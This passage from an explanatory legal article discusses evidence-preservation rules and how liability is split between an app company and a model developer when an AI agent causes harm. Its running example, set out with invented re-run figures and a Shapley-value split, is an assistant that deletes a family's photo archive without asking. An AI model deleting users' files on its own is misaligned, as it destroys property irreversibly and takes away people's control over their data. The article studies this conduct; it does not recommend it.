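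### When the evidence is gone

Tracing matters in a lawsuit only if the evidence survives. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic information that a party should have kept for expected or current litigation. The rule applies if the party did not take reasonable steps to keep the information and it cannot be restored or replaced.

If the loss of a log harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about it. The judge can impose the most severe sanctions only if the party that lost the log is found to have meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. Those sanctions are telling the jury to presume that the log was unfavorable and deciding the whole case against that party.

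Suppose the software company automatically deletes its logs after 30 days. It risks sanctions if it receives the wholesaler's complaint on day 10 and still lets the logs be deleted, but probably not if it first hears of the problem on day 40 and had no earlier reason to expect a claim. A zero-data-retention agreement may protect a model provider even better, since the rule covers lost information and does not by itself require anyone to create a record.

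Fifteen Republican state attorneys general sent OpenAI a formal demand to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, according to Park's *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*. Such a demand makes it much harder for a company to say that it did not expect litigation. It could matter for the model as well as the logs, because the states could ask a court to order re-runs if OpenAI still has a usable copy of the encrypted model behind the attack.

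In California state courts, the state's own rules generally protect a party that loses data through the routine, good-faith operation of its computer system, but the party still has a duty to preserve evidence. A jury may also consider whether a party willfully suppressed evidence.

The EU directive can be more favorable to victims because a court can presume a defect without finding that the company meant to hide anything. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that had already deleted its logs might argue that it had nothing to disclose. The family could then try to invoke the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, but would still have to show that a defect or causal link was likely.

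### Who bears the loss in the end

These rules make tracing less necessary for some victims. The family with the deleted photos may be able to rely on presumptions. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can collect the full €6,000 from any one of them without establishing whether the app or the model was more to blame. A victim in California also doesn't have to argue about whether the agent acted on its own.

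The companies still have to settle that question between themselves. An app company that pays the family can seek a contribution from the model developer under national law, where it may not benefit from the family's presumptions. Germany's 1989 Product Liability Act, for example, makes the split depend especially on which party mainly caused the damage. Suppose the app company re-runs the assistant and gets these invented results:

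| Version | Runs in which the assistant deletes the archive |
|---|---|
| As sold | 60% |
| Original model, with an app that asks before deleting many files | 4% |
| Different model, with the original app | 6% |
| Both changes | 1% |

Either change nearly eliminates the deletions, so the app's design and the model's behavior were both necessary. Shapley values are one way to divide the drop of 59 percentage points. Changing the app accounts for 56 points if it is done first and 5 if it is done second, an average of 30.5. Changing the model accounts for 54 points if it is done first and 3 if it is done second, an average of 28.5. If the court split the €6,000 in these proportions, the app company would bear about €3,100 and the developer about €2,900.

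A court may reasonably choose a different split, because the calculation ignores fault. If the developer had warned app companies never to let the model delete files without confirmation, most of the loss should probably fall on the app company. The developer might escape liability entirely, since a component maker has a defense if the defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. Re-runs with a different app would be important evidence for that defense.

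The contract may also have settled the matter. Under the directive, an app company can't recover from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a small enterprise when it placed the component on the market and the app company had agreed to waive the claim. Expert re-runs could cost more than a €6,000 loss, so companies have a good reason to agree in advance how to share losses. Tracing is more likely to be worth the cost when the loss is large or the same failure has affected many customers.
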